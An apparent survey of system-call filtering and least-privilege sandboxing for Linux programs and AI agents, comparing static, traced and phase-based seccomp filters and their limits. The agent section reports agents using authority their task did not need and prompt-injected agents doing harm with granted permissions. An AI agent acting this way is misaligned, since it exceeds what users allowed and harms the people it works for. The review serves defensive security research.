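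Evidence conflicts on whether sysfilter's filters allow every system call that ordinary programs need. DeMarinis and colleagues applied the filters to 411 programs and ran about 38,500 tests, all of which passed. But Thévenon and colleagues report that sysfilter missed required calls in their comparison of six programs, which included three of the same applications. They attribute this mainly to wrappers. Different software versions might explain the disagreement. DeMarinis and colleagues also left out tests that started arbitrary external programs, which may have hidden some failures.

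Chestnut needed more corrections. Its tool for compiled programs missed 13 of SQLite's system calls, which the developers found only by running the program and then had to add. They attribute the omissions to unusual cases that a finished version could handle. Its source-code tool did better in a trial on a public Nginx server, which ran with the filter for six months and handled about 100,000 requests without a violation. That is encouraging, but the trial covered only one server and the features its visitors used.

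All of these methods are a poor fit for programs that run arbitrary scripts. DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter isn't meant for command interpreters or similar programs, and Thévenon and colleagues exclude interpreters such as Python's. An interpreter's compiled code has to support every script it might run, but the system calls it actually makes depend on the script. Coding agents do much of their work through such programs. A filter computed from the shell's or Python's code would be the same for every task, whether the agent was repairing the leap-year test or summarising a document.

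## Inferring permissions from observed behaviour

In dynamic analysis, or tracing, researchers run a program, record the system calls it makes and block all others. The method works for any program and requires no source code, call graph or guesses about where a function pointer might lead. For a script, a recording of one run shows more about what the script needs than its interpreter's code does. The weakness is that a program may later need a call it didn't make during the recording.

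### Recording what a program uses

Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, ran automatic tests on eight popular containers, including the web server Nginx and the databases Redis and MySQL. They recorded each container's system calls and turned the list into a seccomp filter. The lists stopped growing within two minutes and contained 66 to 105 calls each. Docker, the software that ran the containers, allows more than 300 by default.

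Wan and colleagues then tried 30 typical tasks, such as fetching a web page or adding a database record, and the filters blocked none of them. This check was easy to pass because all nine Redis tasks and all five MySQL tasks repeated operations from the recorded tests. A list that has stopped growing also shows only that the recorded tests no longer trigger new calls.

Traced lists usually contain few unnecessary calls, but they can include some that the program itself doesn't need. When Wan and colleagues traced a container that only prints a message, its list had 24 calls. Of these, 22 were included because Docker applies the filter before it finishes setting up the container.

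The more serious problem is that traced lists are unsound, because a trace can't prove that a program will never make a certain call. Suppose someone records the backup program every night for a month, and the disk never fills up. The resulting filter leaves out the calls for sending email. When the disk later fills up, the filter blocks the email that would warn the owner.

Recording more runs is an inefficient way to capture rare behaviour. If a program takes some path in one run out of 1,000, 100 independent recordings have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and 1,000 recordings still have a 37% chance. Tests that deliberately trigger unusual situations are more efficient. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of sandboxes for Android apps, notes that a sandbox should become more accurate as the tests cover more of the app's code.

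Another option is to keep learning after the program is deployed. *Timeloops* (2022) describes a system that does this, but its responses to the first requests are slow. Real traffic exercises the features that people use, but a system that learns from it must also decide whether a new call is legitimate or part of an attack.

### Combining traces with static analysis

Chestnut has an optional second stage, Finalyzer, that uses traces to correct the list from its static analysis. As *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* explains, Finalyzer pauses the program at each new kind of call, records the call and allows it from then on. Afterwards it adds any recorded calls missing from the static list, and it can also remove calls the program never made. Developers should use it only in a safe environment, since it would also record an attacker's calls.

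Finalyzer added 29 calls across seven of the 18 compiled programs tested, including the 13 that Chestnut had missed for SQLite. Chestnut's developers say that only two commands, both from the version-control program Git, failed without this stage. Those commands start a second program, which inherits Git's filter. It is hard to see why the other additions were unnecessary, since without them the filter would have blocked calls that the programs made.

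Allowing more system calls can only make a filter more likely to permit everything the program needs. Removing calls that the tests didn't use makes the filter tighter but gives up the main advantage of static analysis, its coverage of code the tests never run. For the video program FFmpeg, Chestnut's source-code tool listed 63 system calls, and the tests used 27 of them. Removing the other 36 would be risky because the tests ran only 59% of FFmpeg's lines.

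Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology directly compared tracing with static tools, though only on a few programs. Selyem (2024), in *Exploring automated system call sandbox policy generation*, examined SQLite, Redis and the file-listing utility `ls`. The filters derived from tracing allowed 27 to 32 system calls, whereas sysfilter's allowed 80 to 104. Tracing took less than a second per program and sysfilter took 12 to 17 seconds. Selyem did not check whether the programs still worked with the filters applied.

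Khartskhaev (2024), in *System Call Sandboxing*, tested traced filters on four programs. For `ls`, the traced filter allowed 39 system calls, while the static analysis tool Callander allowed 77. Three programs worked normally under their traced filters. The fourth, the window manager Openbox, could no longer launch applications, possibly because of the software that applied the filter. Khartskhaev tested each filter with the same actions used to record it, so the three successes are weak evidence of how the filters would handle new actions.

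The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of program. Selyem's recording of SQLite, based on a few hand-picked inputs, contained 32 system calls, while Chestnut's contained 72. For Redis, the figures were 27 and 42. Different versions and set-ups may explain part of the gap, but a filter based on the shorter SQLite list could well have broken features that the longer recording covered.

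Thévenon and colleagues reject tracing for production filters because it can miss required calls. Their comparison of tools cannot measure how often that happens, because they treated the traced calls as the required set, so tracing would score perfectly by definition.

### Turning access logs into rules

A system-call list has at most a few hundred entries, but a list of every file or record that somebody opened would be far longer and would not cover files created later. Policy mining addresses this by generalising a log of past requests into rules. For example, a rule might allow contractors to open the test server without listing them by name.

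A policy miner usually starts with a log of permitted and refused requests and searches for the smallest set of rules that allows every permitted request and none of the refused ones. Finding the smallest set is impractical for large logs, so most miners use a greedy method, repeatedly choosing the candidate rule that covers the most permitted requests not yet covered. If the smallest policy has *s* rules and the log has *m* permitted requests, the greedy method needs at most *s*(1 + ln *m*) rules. This guarantee holds only if the candidates include the rules of the smallest policy.

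Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, argue that conventional miners often fail this condition. These miners build candidate rules from attributes that the logged requests share, so they handle exceptions that appear only a few times poorly. Kumar and colleagues instead asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to propose rules based on the meaning of the attributes. An ordinary program then discarded every proposal that would allow a refused request, and a greedy selector chose among the rest. The researchers also told the model why its first proposals had failed and gave it a second attempt.

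They tested the method on two invented organisations, a general IT company and a financial firm, each with nine hand-written rules. For each organisation they generated five logs with 2,000 permitted and 600 refused requests, and set aside 20% for testing. Recall is the share of permitted test requests that the mined policy allowed, and the false-grant rate is the share of refused test requests that it allowed.

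| Source of candidate rules | IT: recall | IT: false grants | Finance: recall | Finance: false grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional miner | 98.8% | 4.8% | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| Language model | 99.4% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Both | 99.8% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Combining both sources gave the highest recall in each organisation. The resulting policies averaged 9.2 to 9.6 rules, close to the ideal nine. The model did best on its own in the IT company, where the rarest rule had only 6 to 12 examples. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of attributes and values with meaningless codes, the model recovered 33% of the IT company's rules instead of 100% in the one log they tested. The share recovered did not change in the financial firm, where every rule had at least 19 examples. The model's general knowledge can therefore make up for missing evidence, but some of the resulting rules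 partly reflect what is usual elsewhere.

The check on proposals was essential because, across five model set-ups, 53% of first-round proposals and 27% of second-round proposals would have allowed a request logged as refused. The check covers only logged refusals, however, so a rule can pass it and still be too broad.

Suppose a log shows contractors opening the test server 50 times, always from company laptops. A rule that lets contractors open the server from any device fits this log as well as a rule that requires a company laptop. Only a request from another device could show which rule is correct, and the log contains none.

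This happened in one of the IT company's logs. The model recovered eight of the nine rules exactly, but for the ninth it produced a broader rule that covered the same 54 permitted requests. Nothing in the log distinguished the two rules. The broader rule then allowed one test request that the company's real policy refused, which was the only false grant in that run. Kumar and colleagues call such errors benign. They are less reassuring for security, because the false-grant rate is an average over ordinary requests, whereas an attacker would look for the requests that are wrongly granted.

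### Learning an agent's permissions from past runs

Kumar and colleagues studied access by employees, not agents. The first difficulty with agents is that the program being traced barely determines what happens. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing "all possible programs at once". Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with Python, so they traced a web framework running on it instead of the bare interpreter. Traces of an agent are likewise more informative if the agent has a narrow job.

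Policy mining also needs examples of refused requests. An agent that runs with all its user's rights may never have a request refused, in which case its log contains only permitted actions. The smallest policy that fits such a log is a single rule allowing everything.

The best evidence on coverage comes from Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*. Their system learns from past runs which tools an agent calls, in what order, and whether the values it passes to those tools come from the user or from untrusted data. It blocks actions that do not fit those patterns and asks a language model to decide unclear cases. They tested it on seven agents with separate jobs, such as banking or shopping.

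The system allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs when the test runs resembled the training runs, but only 64.4% on a separate set of tasks from existing benchmarks. This drop occurred partly because the new tasks involved unfamiliar sequences of tools. Details such as account numbers were also in documents rather than in the requests themselves, which made legitimate actions look like attacks. A second version, based on simpler rules, allowed 89.3% of legitimate runs it had not seen, and 99.8% when it had seen every test run.

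More past runs would presumably help, but Sequeira and colleagues expect agents, tools and usage to keep changing, so coverage is "never static". They report only how many legitimate runs and attacks the system lets through, not how much unneeded access remains.

An agent can produce a new trace even when it repeats a familiar task. Sequeira and colleagues found that rewording a request while keeping its goal changed which information an agent looked up. They tested their system on stored recordings because running the agents again would have produced different ones. Shi and colleagues also list randomness between runs as a threat to their results. No published study appears to measure how many times an agent must repeat one task before it stops using new permissions. The comparable figure that Wan and colleagues reported for containers is two minutes.

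A successful run may also include actions the task did not require. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* observes that agents can finish a task while using authority that the user did not grant or the task does not need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. Without such training, an agent might switch to an administrator's tool because an ordinary one briefly failed, and a policy learned from that run would include the administrator's tool as a standing permission.

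Recordings can also preserve attacks. Wan and colleagues warn that if a container is already malicious during testing, its harmful calls end up on the list of allowed calls. Sequeira and colleagues avoided this by counting a run as benign only if none of the data the agent could read contained a planted instruction. They could check this because they controlled the data, but a company with months of ordinary agent logs usually cannot be sure that the data its agents could read was free of planted instructions.

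One remedy is to learn from corrected mistakes as well as from successes. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) stores short lessons about what an agent may do, but only when feedback on a completed run supports them. The lessons describe general limits and their exceptions without naming particular tools. This approach depends on a person or test recognising that the agent exceeded its limits.

Another method is to repeat the task without a permission and see whether it still succeeds, as Shi and colleagues do in *Aletheia*. For *n* permissions, this takes *n* + 1 runs. Their tool flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in their test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Harmless files cost an average of $0.22 each to check. Every run used the same model and the same small task, renaming a function, so a permission that was unnecessary there might still be needed for other work in the same repository.

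## Narrowing a filter to a configuration or a phase of execution

Most filters computed from code or recorded runs don't change while the program runs, so they must allow every system call it needs at any point. A web server, for example, reads its settings, claims a network port and starts its worker processes just after launch, then may answer requests for months without doing any of this again. Attackers usually reach the server during those months, when the filter still allows the calls the server needed at start-up. These often include execve, which runs another program.

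### Splitting a server's run in two

*Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) proposed installing a stricter filter once a server has finished starting up. The method, temporal specialization, divides the run into an initialization phase and a serving phase. It works on servers written in C and needs their source code.

A person first chooses the transition point, the function at which the server begins to handle requests. In the Apache web server this is `child_main`, where each worker process begins. In the database Memcached it is the start of the request-handling loop. Ghavamnia and colleagues left this step manual because it is needed only once per program, and they considered it fairly easy even in unfamiliar code.

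The tool then builds a call graph of the whole program, using pointer analysis to estimate which functions each function pointer could call. These estimates are far too broad. At one place in Apache, the analysis reported 136 possible targets, of which only seven were real. Such errors are especially harmful when separating two phases, because one false connection from the serving code to a start-up function can put that function's system calls back on the serving list.

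To remove false connections, the tool first compares argument types and drops functions that don't match the call. It compares only structured types, which group several values together, because C converts freely between simple types such as integers. This step removed about 70% of the connections in Nginx's call graph. Palit and colleagues later warned that such comparisons can also remove functions a program needs.

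The tool also drops functions whose addresses appear only in code the program never reaches, much as sysfilter does. This removes one of Apache's logging functions, which can start another program. Without the two pruning steps, execve would have stayed on Apache's serving list.

Finally, the tool follows the pruned graph from the transition point through the program and its libraries and collects every system call it reaches. A seccomp filter installed at the transition point blocks all the others.

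Ghavamnia and colleagues compared these filters with library specialization, which produces one list for the whole run by ignoring library functions the program can never reach. They also counted how many of 17 security-critical calls each method blocked. These calls were chosen because attack code often uses them.

| Server | Calls allowed, whole run | Calls allowed, serving | Critical calls blocked, whole run | Critical calls blocked, serving |
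|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | 4 | 6 |
| Apache | 105 | 79 | 7 | 11 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | 4 | 9 |
| Bind | 127 | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | 6 | 8 |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | 8 | 10 |

The serving filters allowed about 19% fewer calls in total. Across the six servers, they blocked 53 of the 102 combinations of server and critical call, 51% more than the 35 that library specialization blocked. The other 49 remained allowed, in part because servers need to connect to databases and set memory permissions while they work.

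Some start-up calls also remained allowed. Ghavamnia and colleagues expected to block listen, which prepares a server to accept connections, but could do so in only three of the six servers. They suspect that false edges in the call graph are the cause.

By blocking system calls, temporal specialization also neutralised 53 known kernel vulnerabilities in at least one server, 13 more than library specialization by the paper's count. That count overstates the gain, because library specialization already neutralised ten of those 13 in two of the six servers, and temporal specialization raised the number of servers to four. Eleven of the 13 involve execve, so most of the improvement came from blocking that call in Nginx and Apache.

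### Finding phases in compiled programs

SysPart, by Rajagopalan and colleagues, works without source code and chooses the transition point automatically. It relies on servers normally answering requests in a loop. SysPart finds all the loops in the compiled program by looking for places where the code jumps back to a point it must already have passed. It then runs the server and times how long each thread, a separate line of execution within a process, spends in each outermost loop. The loop that takes the most time is the thread's main loop, and SysPart installs the filter just before it.

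This worked on all six servers that Ghavamnia and colleagues used. Starting a server and leaving it idle was enough, because an idle server waits inside its main loop. SysPart also found main loops in auxiliary threads, including six in Memcached. These threads need filters too, since an attacker who controls a restricted thread might otherwise make a forbidden call through an unrestricted one.

SysPart's list includes calls that the program makes after leaving the main loop, which temporal specialization had left out. For example, when the name server Bind shuts down, its clean-up code makes a call that the temporal filter blocks, so the server stops abruptly.

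Rajagopalan and colleagues found 11 problems in the software for temporal specialization, and its developers confirmed them. Seven caused the software to miss system calls that programs needed. For instance, it could not determine which number a program passed to the general `syscall()` function. The original tests, in which each server answered 100 requests, had revealed no errors. A sound method can therefore produce filters that block calls a program needs if its implementation has bugs, and a short test may not expose them.

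SysPart's filters allowed an average of 94 system calls in the main loop, compared with about 85 for a corrected version of temporal specialization and 107 for sysfilter's whole-run filters. The paper gives the gap between SysPart and temporal specialization as 8.33%, but its counts match that figure only if both tools use the manually chosen transition points and the errors in temporal specialization are left uncorrected. With the main loops SysPart identifies and the corrected version of temporal specialization, the gap is about 11%.

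The average also does not show SysPart's most important loss, which is that it allowed execve in Apache and Nginx, where temporal specialization had blocked it. Without source code, SysPart could not rule out that a function pointer might lead to that call. SysPart also had little effect on Abyss, a closed-source web server whose main program needs 86 calls. Narrowing the filter to the main loop removed four calls for two of its six threads, one call for another, and none for the other three.

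Filters must also allow the system calls that optional libraries need. When Rajagopalan and colleagues enabled encrypted connections in Apache, the libraries it loaded at run time needed 14 more system calls. Temporal specialization does not handle libraries loaded this way, so its filter could block those calls and break encrypted connections.

B-Side also finds phases in compiled programs. Thévenon and colleagues derive them from an automaton, a model of states and the possible moves between them. In one example, filters based on these phases would allow 11–13% fewer types of system call than a filter for the whole run. According to Rossi and colleagues, using such filters would require changing the kernel or running a separate monitoring program.

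### Leaving out features that nobody has turned on

Temporal specialization had to allow execve in Lighttpd and Redis, even though only optional features that are off by default use it. A program's code contains all its features, and a call graph alone does not show which ones a user has enabled. Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis (2022) address this in *C2C* ("configuration to code"), which uses the configuration to identify the enabled features. They give the example of an Apache plug-in for encrypted connections, which can run an external program to obtain random numbers. None of the published configurations they examined used this option, but earlier methods kept execve whenever the plug-in was enabled.

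A developer tells C2C which data types hold the program's settings and where the program finishes reading them. This took less than an hour for each program tested. During compilation, C2C finds the branches that depend on a setting and adds code to record the setting's value. When the program starts, C2C uses the recorded values to work out which branches can never run. It then identifies the functions that only those branches use and blocks the system calls that only those functions make, but leaves the functions in the program.

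C2C cannot always predict which way a branch will go. Nginx, for example, compresses a reply only if it is longer than a configured minimum, and reply lengths vary. In such cases C2C keeps both outcomes if the setting is in use, which makes the filter looser but avoids breaking the program.

The backup program that emails its owner when the disk is full shows the limits of narrowing a filter to a configuration. If the owner has not set up a remote server, the uploading code can never run, but the email code must stay because the disk may fill up on any night. If both features use the same calls to open a network connection, turning off uploads does not remove those calls from the list.

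The effect is clearest in Wget, a command-line tool for downloading files. Library and temporal specialization both allowed it 92 calls. With Wget's default options, C2C allowed only 78 and blocked execve. When the user turned on an option that starts another program to ask for a password, C2C allowed all 92 again. For Apache with the settings from one published WordPress package, C2C reduced the serving list from 103 calls to 97 and again blocked execve. C2C made no difference for the mail server OpenSMTPD, whose settings don't affect which calls it needs.

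C2C neutralised 88 known kernel vulnerabilities, each in at least one of ten programs. For 32 of them, it protected at least one program that library and temporal specialization had left exposed. But those methods had already neutralised 30 of the 32 in at least one other program, and for 12 of the 32, the added protection came from blocking a single system call, setsockopt, in the database PostgreSQL. The 88 can't be compared with the 53 that Ghavamnia and colleagues reported for temporal specialization, because the two evaluations used different methods to link vulnerabilities to system calls.

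C2C also slows start-up. Small programs such as Wget took about a second to start with it, and PostgreSQL took about 100 seconds. Such a delay is acceptable for a server that runs for months, but not for a command that somebody runs many times a day.

### Why seccomp filters can only tighten

A process can add a seccomp filter but never remove one. When it has several, the kernel checks each call against all of them and applies the strictest result, so a new filter that allows execve has no effect if an older one forbids it. An attacker therefore can't undo the restrictions, but neither can a program that later needs a forbidden call.

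Suppose a program goes through phases 1 to *n* in order, and phase *i* needs the set of calls *Rᵢ*. If filters can only tighten, the filter for phase *i* must allow everything needed from then on:

*Gᵢ* = *Rᵢ* ∪ *Rᵢ₊₁* ∪ … ∪ *Rₙ*

The first phase's filter must therefore allow every call needed during the whole run, and only the last phase is certain to get a filter that allows just the calls it needs. If the program can return from a later phase to an earlier one, every phase in that cycle must have the same filter. For example, a server that rereads its settings on request must keep the calls for reading them throughout the run.

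A program also passes its filter on to the programs it starts, so the filter must allow every system call that any of them needs. *SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) measured how many more calls this allows than a program itself needs in a set of shell scripts, using sysfilter to compute each program's list. Bash needed 84 calls for its own work but had to allow 173 in a script that processed audio using three other programs. In another script, xargs, which runs commands on a list of items, needed 51 calls but had to allow 109.

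A coding agent's shell would have the same problem, because its filter must cover every program that the agent might run from it.

### Exchanging filters when a program starts

With SysXCHG, each time a process starts a new program, the kernel replaces the previous program's filter with the one stored in the new program's file. The new filter may allow calls that the old one blocked. Filters that a developer installed by hand stay in place, and a process can still only make them stricter.

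If a new program can gain permissions, an attacker could exploit this by altering a program's filter or starting a program that has none. SysXCHG therefore requires an administrator to digitally sign each program together with its filter, and the kernel will not start a protected program if the signature is missing or no longer matches.

In the audio script, exchanging filters would let Bash run with its own 84 calls instead of 173. Gaidis and colleagues report that the method removes all the excess calls caused by inheritance. The lists themselves are still too broad because they include every call that sysfilter could not rule out.

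The slowdown was small. With a faster filtering mechanism that Gaidis and colleagues built, exchanging filters and checking signatures added at most 1.71% to the running time of larger workloads, such as processing video or building software packages. For short scripts that finish within milliseconds, the maximum was 3.30%. With ordinary seccomp filters, the maximum was 2.74% for the larger workloads and 7.81% for the short scripts.

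Adoption is the greater obstacle, because SysXCHG adds about 600 lines to the Linux kernel. Unless the kernel's maintainers accept such changes, someone has to reapply and perhaps adapt them with every update.

### Changing filters without changing the application

Temporal specialization, SysPart and C2C run on an unmodified kernel, but each adds code to the application to install the filter. *Transparent Temporally-Specialized System Call Filters* (Rossi, Beretta and colleagues, 2025) changes neither the application nor the kernel's source code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small, checked programs into the kernel and run them whenever a chosen function runs.

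The developer names the functions that mark the start of each phase and runs the application in a test environment, where eBPF programs record a list of the system calls made in each phase. In normal use, eBPF programs detect when the application reaches one of the named functions and switch to that phase's list. Calls outside the list fail with a permission error. Because the lists come from test runs, they can omit rare but necessary calls, as can any filter built from traces.

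This reduced requests handled per second by 2.0% for Nginx, 10.3% for Lighttpd and 12.1% for Apache compared with seccomp, which adds overhead of its own.

SysComb, the fuller version of this work, lets developers choose between two strategies. The first can only remove permissions as the program runs, as seccomp does. The second gives each phase its own list of permissions, so a later phase can regain ones that an earlier phase lacked. To stop an attacker from jumping to a phase with more permissions, SysComb records which phases followed one another in testing and blocks any other sequence.

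Rossi and colleagues tested both strategies on nine servers, dividing each run into four phases. They measured how much smaller each phase's list was than a single list for the whole run.

| Phase | Reduction if filters only tighten | Reduction if filters can widen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving requests | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

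Allowing filters to widen helped a great deal while servers started up and waited for connections, but made almost no difference while they served requests. Servers handle data from strangers when serving requests, so the simpler rule that filters can only tighten gives up little protection when it matters most. For 17 of 45 recent kernel vulnerabilities, the filter for the serving phase protected more of the servers than a single filter did.

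### Few, ordered and visible phases

These methods work best on programs with a small number of phases. Temporal specialization uses two, and SysComb's tests used four. The approach suits servers better than command-line tools, which often do one job and exit. When Ghavamnia and colleagues applied temporal specialization to Wget, Curl and Tar for comparison with C2C, it removed no calls that library specialization hadn't already removed.

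The phases also need a predictable order. Tightening helps only if a program permanently stops needing some calls, and SysComb's more flexible strategy requires knowing in advance which phase can follow which. Similarly, C2C needs the settings to be fixed before the program starts processing outside data, so it could not handle Vsftpd, a file server that rereads its settings whenever a client makes a request.

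Finally, the boundary between phases has to correspond to a particular function or loop in the code. Rossi and colleagues note that SysComb does not directly support Python or JavaScript programs, because the compiled code it monitors belongs to the interpreter, not the script. To support them, someone would have to find interpreter functions that show what the script is doing.

SysPart's timing method would probably identify the main loop of an agent's runtime as a single phase. But everything the agent does happens inside that loop. The agent may edit a file on one turn, download a package on the next and make another edit after that. The order depends on the model's output, which does not appear in the runtime's code.

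## What system-call filters stop and what they leave open

System-call filters restrict hijacked programs and protect the kernel, but papers on filters mostly measure kernel protection. These papers count the system calls a filter removes, the known kernel vulnerabilities it makes unreachable, or the sample attacks it stops. None of these counts directly measures how well a filter would work against a determined attacker, who would look for whatever it still allows.

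### What the counts measure

Counting removed calls treats all calls as equally dangerous. In the Debian study by DeMarinis and colleagues, a typical filter blocked about three-quarters of the kernel's calls. But many calls are of little use to an attacker, and a single call that starts another program may be enough for an attack. *Protect the System Call, Protect (Most of) the World with BASTION* (Jelesnianski, Ismail and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a call is. It lists 20 sensitive calls, whereas Ghavamnia and colleagues counted 17 critical calls for temporal specialization.

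Counting vulnerabilities is more informative. DeMarinis and colleagues took 23 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and checked how many of about 30,000 programs restricted by sysfilter could still make the system calls involved. The table shows some of the results.

| Calls involved in the vulnerability | Purpose | Programs that could still make them |
|---|---|---|
| sendto, sendmsg | Send data over a connection | 62.7% |
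| setsockopt | Change a connection's settings | 57.1% |
| execve, execveat | Start another program | 55.2% |
| mount | Attach a disk or folder | 37.5% |
| keyctl | Manage keys stored in the kernel | 9.3% |
| ptrace | Inspect or control another process | 0.4% |
| bpf | Load small programs into the kernel | 0.1% |

For 10 of the 23 vulnerabilities, more than half of the programs kept access to the system calls involved, while for eight, fewer than 1% did. Filters are therefore very good at closing off rarely used parts of the kernel but much weaker at protecting the parts that ordinary programs use, such as networking. The percentages give every program equal weight, although an attacker can reach a web server far more easily than a desktop calculator.

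Counts of this kind, including those for temporal specialization and C2C, cover only known bugs. An attacker needs just one bug that the filter leaves reachable, and it may be previously unknown.

Copy Fail, a kernel bug that lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine, shows how much a filter can help. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, it affected most Linux distributions released since 2017, and a working exploit appeared within 24 hours of its disclosure on 29 April 2026. The exploit needs an unusual type of socket, which Docker's default container profiles allowed. Docker (2026) blocked this route in version 29.4.3, which protected machines whose kernels still had the bug. On 27 May, Ubuntu users were still waiting for a corrected kernel.

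### Dangerous calls that programs need

A filter has to allow every call its program needs, and attackers want some of the same calls. Even the trivial `/bin/false` needs mmap and mprotect to load its libraries, and these calls also control whether a program can run memory as code. Nginx can use execve to replace the running server with a newer version, so a filter for the whole run must allow execve even if the owner never updates the server this way.

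Different calls can also have similar effects. Linux has two calls for starting a program and several for sending data, and the table above lists pairs of calls that involve the same bug. Removing only one call from such a pair shortens the list but may not add protection.

An attacker may therefore be able to do harm with allowed calls alone. Security researchers named this idea mimicry in the early 2000s, while studying intrusion detectors that learned a program's normal sequences of system calls and flagged unusual ones. An attack that used normal-looking sequences went undetected. A seccomp filter is even easier to evade this way because it ignores the order of calls. An agent misled by prompt injection can likewise do harm using only the permissions its policy grants.

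BASTION, the system that Jelesnianski and colleagues built, addresses this problem by checking how a program uses its 20 most sensitive calls. While compiling the program, it records three things about each call:

- whether the program makes the call directly or through a function pointer
- which chains of functions lead to the call
- where the values passed to the call should come from

When the program makes a sensitive call, a separate monitoring process compares it with these records. For execve in Nginx, the monitor checks that the call came from the update function and that nobody has altered the name of the program to start.

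Jelesnianski and colleagues found that BASTION blocked all 32 attacks they studied, including exploits for known bugs in Nginx and PHP. The first check, the closest to an ordinary filter, would have stopped only 10. The check on function chains would have stopped 29, and the check on values would have stopped all 32. The three attacks that only the value check caught had reached a sensitive call by a legitimate path, so they come closest to mimicry.

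These attacks all used known techniques, so the result provides little evidence about attacks designed with BASTION in mind. Jelesnianski and colleagues accept that an attacker who can freely read and change a program's memory could in theory defeat all three checks, but they expect this to be very difficult.

BASTION slowed Nginx by 0.60%, the file server vsftpd by 1.65% and SQLite by 2.01%. These slowdowns are small because programs make most of their sensitive calls while starting up. Only 26 of the 7,017 places where Nginx's code calls a function involve a sensitive system call.

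However, the 20 calls don't include those for opening, reading and writing files, which an attacker would use to steal data. When Jelesnianski and colleagues added them, Nginx handled 96.7% less data per second. Almost all of this loss happened because the monitor had to fetch information from another process. Jelesnianski and colleagues expect a monitor inside the kernel to avoid most of the loss, but they did not build one.

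BASTION would probably do little to restrict a coding agent's shell. It detects behavior that a program's developers didn't intend, and a shell is meant to start whatever program the user names.

### Data and history that a filter cannot see

Seccomp filters cannot follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation presents this as a safeguard, because a program could otherwise change the data between the filter's check and the kernel's use of it. Filters in the classic format also keep no record of earlier calls.

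*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with system-call filters in containers. The software that launches a container installs the filter, gives up its own privileges and then starts the application with an exec call. The filter has to allow that call, but it cannot track how many times a call has been made, so it usually keeps allowing exec for as long as the container runs, even though many applications never need it again.

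Jia and colleagues changed the kernel so that seccomp filters could use eBPF, the technology behind SysComb. These filters can store information between calls, so a filter could allow exec once and then refuse it. They can also check the data that pointers refer to, because the kernel first copies the data or stops the program from changing it.

The new filters defended against seven known vulnerabilities that classic filters could not safely address. Three involve repeating a call many times, so the filter limits how often the program can make it. Another three involve two calls running at the same time, so the filter makes one wait for the other. For the last, the filter blocks a sequence of calls that the program would never normally make. The program can still use all of these calls for legitimate purposes.

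Jia and colleagues also used eBPF to improve temporal specialization. Because a later phase could now regain permissions, the start-up lists for the six servers they tested were 33.6–55.4% shorter. The lists for serving requests, the riskier phase, stayed the same.

The extra features slow filtering very little. An eBPF filter took about 60 processor cycles per call, compared with 69 for an optimized classic filter. Linux can already support more complex decisions by passing each call to a separate program, but this reduced the servers' throughput by 32–65%.

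Adoption has been harder because kernel developers worried that eBPF would expose the kernel to new bugs. One maintainer preferred the classic format until somebody offered "an overwhelmingly good reason" to change. Jia and colleagues described generating such filters automatically as an open question. This is harder than listing calls because the analysis must predict how often a program makes each call and in what order. If the analysis misses a legitimate sequence, the filter may break the program even if it allows each call individually.

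Some operations never pass through a seccomp filter. With io_uring, a fast interface for reading files and using the network, a program puts a queue of requests in memory that it shares with the kernel. A seccomp filter can control the call that sets up the queue but not the individual requests in it. The kernel developer Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* writes that containers that depended on filtering therefore had to block io_uring completely.

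Bugs in io_uring gave many organizations another reason to block it. Google (2023; also carried by Openwall, 2023) reported that 60% of the kernel exploits submitted to its reward programme over the previous year used io_uring bugs, and that it had paid about $1 million for those exploits. Google turned io_uring off on its production servers and in ChromeOS, and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it. Because these exploits attacked io_uring's own code, they are evidence that the interface was buggy, but they don't measure how often attackers use it to get around filters.

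Axboe addressed the filtering problem by adding a separate kind of filter for io_uring. It can allow or refuse individual operations, such as opening a particular type of network connection. It runs after the kernel has copied the request's data, so it can safely check some details behind pointers. As with seccomp, child processes inherit the filter, and later filters can only tighten it. The kernel's *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h* shows that Linus Torvalds merged the change on 10 February 2026, shortly before the first test version of Linux 7.0. To use this filter, a tool like sysfilter would have to work out which io_uring operations a program needs as well as which system calls.

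### Bugs behind permitted calls

Checking a call more carefully does not help if legitimate-looking requests can trigger a bug in the kernel code behind it. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes such a bug in Unix-domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A process inside a container can exploit it to take over the host. Copy Fail needed an unusual socket type, but ordinary operations in standard containers can reach this bug, so blocking those operations could break many applications. The kernel's developers fixed the bug on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not yet released the fix when a security firm published an exploit on 22 September.

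*SHARD* (Abubakar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) limits how much kernel code a permitted system call can run. The same call may need different kernel code in different programs. For example, Nginx uses the write call only for files, while Redis also uses it for network connections, and the two programs share less than a third of the kernel instructions involved. SHARD therefore gives each program a separate view of the kernel for each system call.

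Abubakar and colleagues build these views by combining test runs with static analysis. If a call used a piece of kernel code during testing, SHARD lets that code run normally. It blocks code that static analysis rules out. The remaining code may be necessary, so SHARD allows it but checks that execution moves only between places that the kernel's code permits. This avoids the usual choice between breaking a program and granting it unchecked access.

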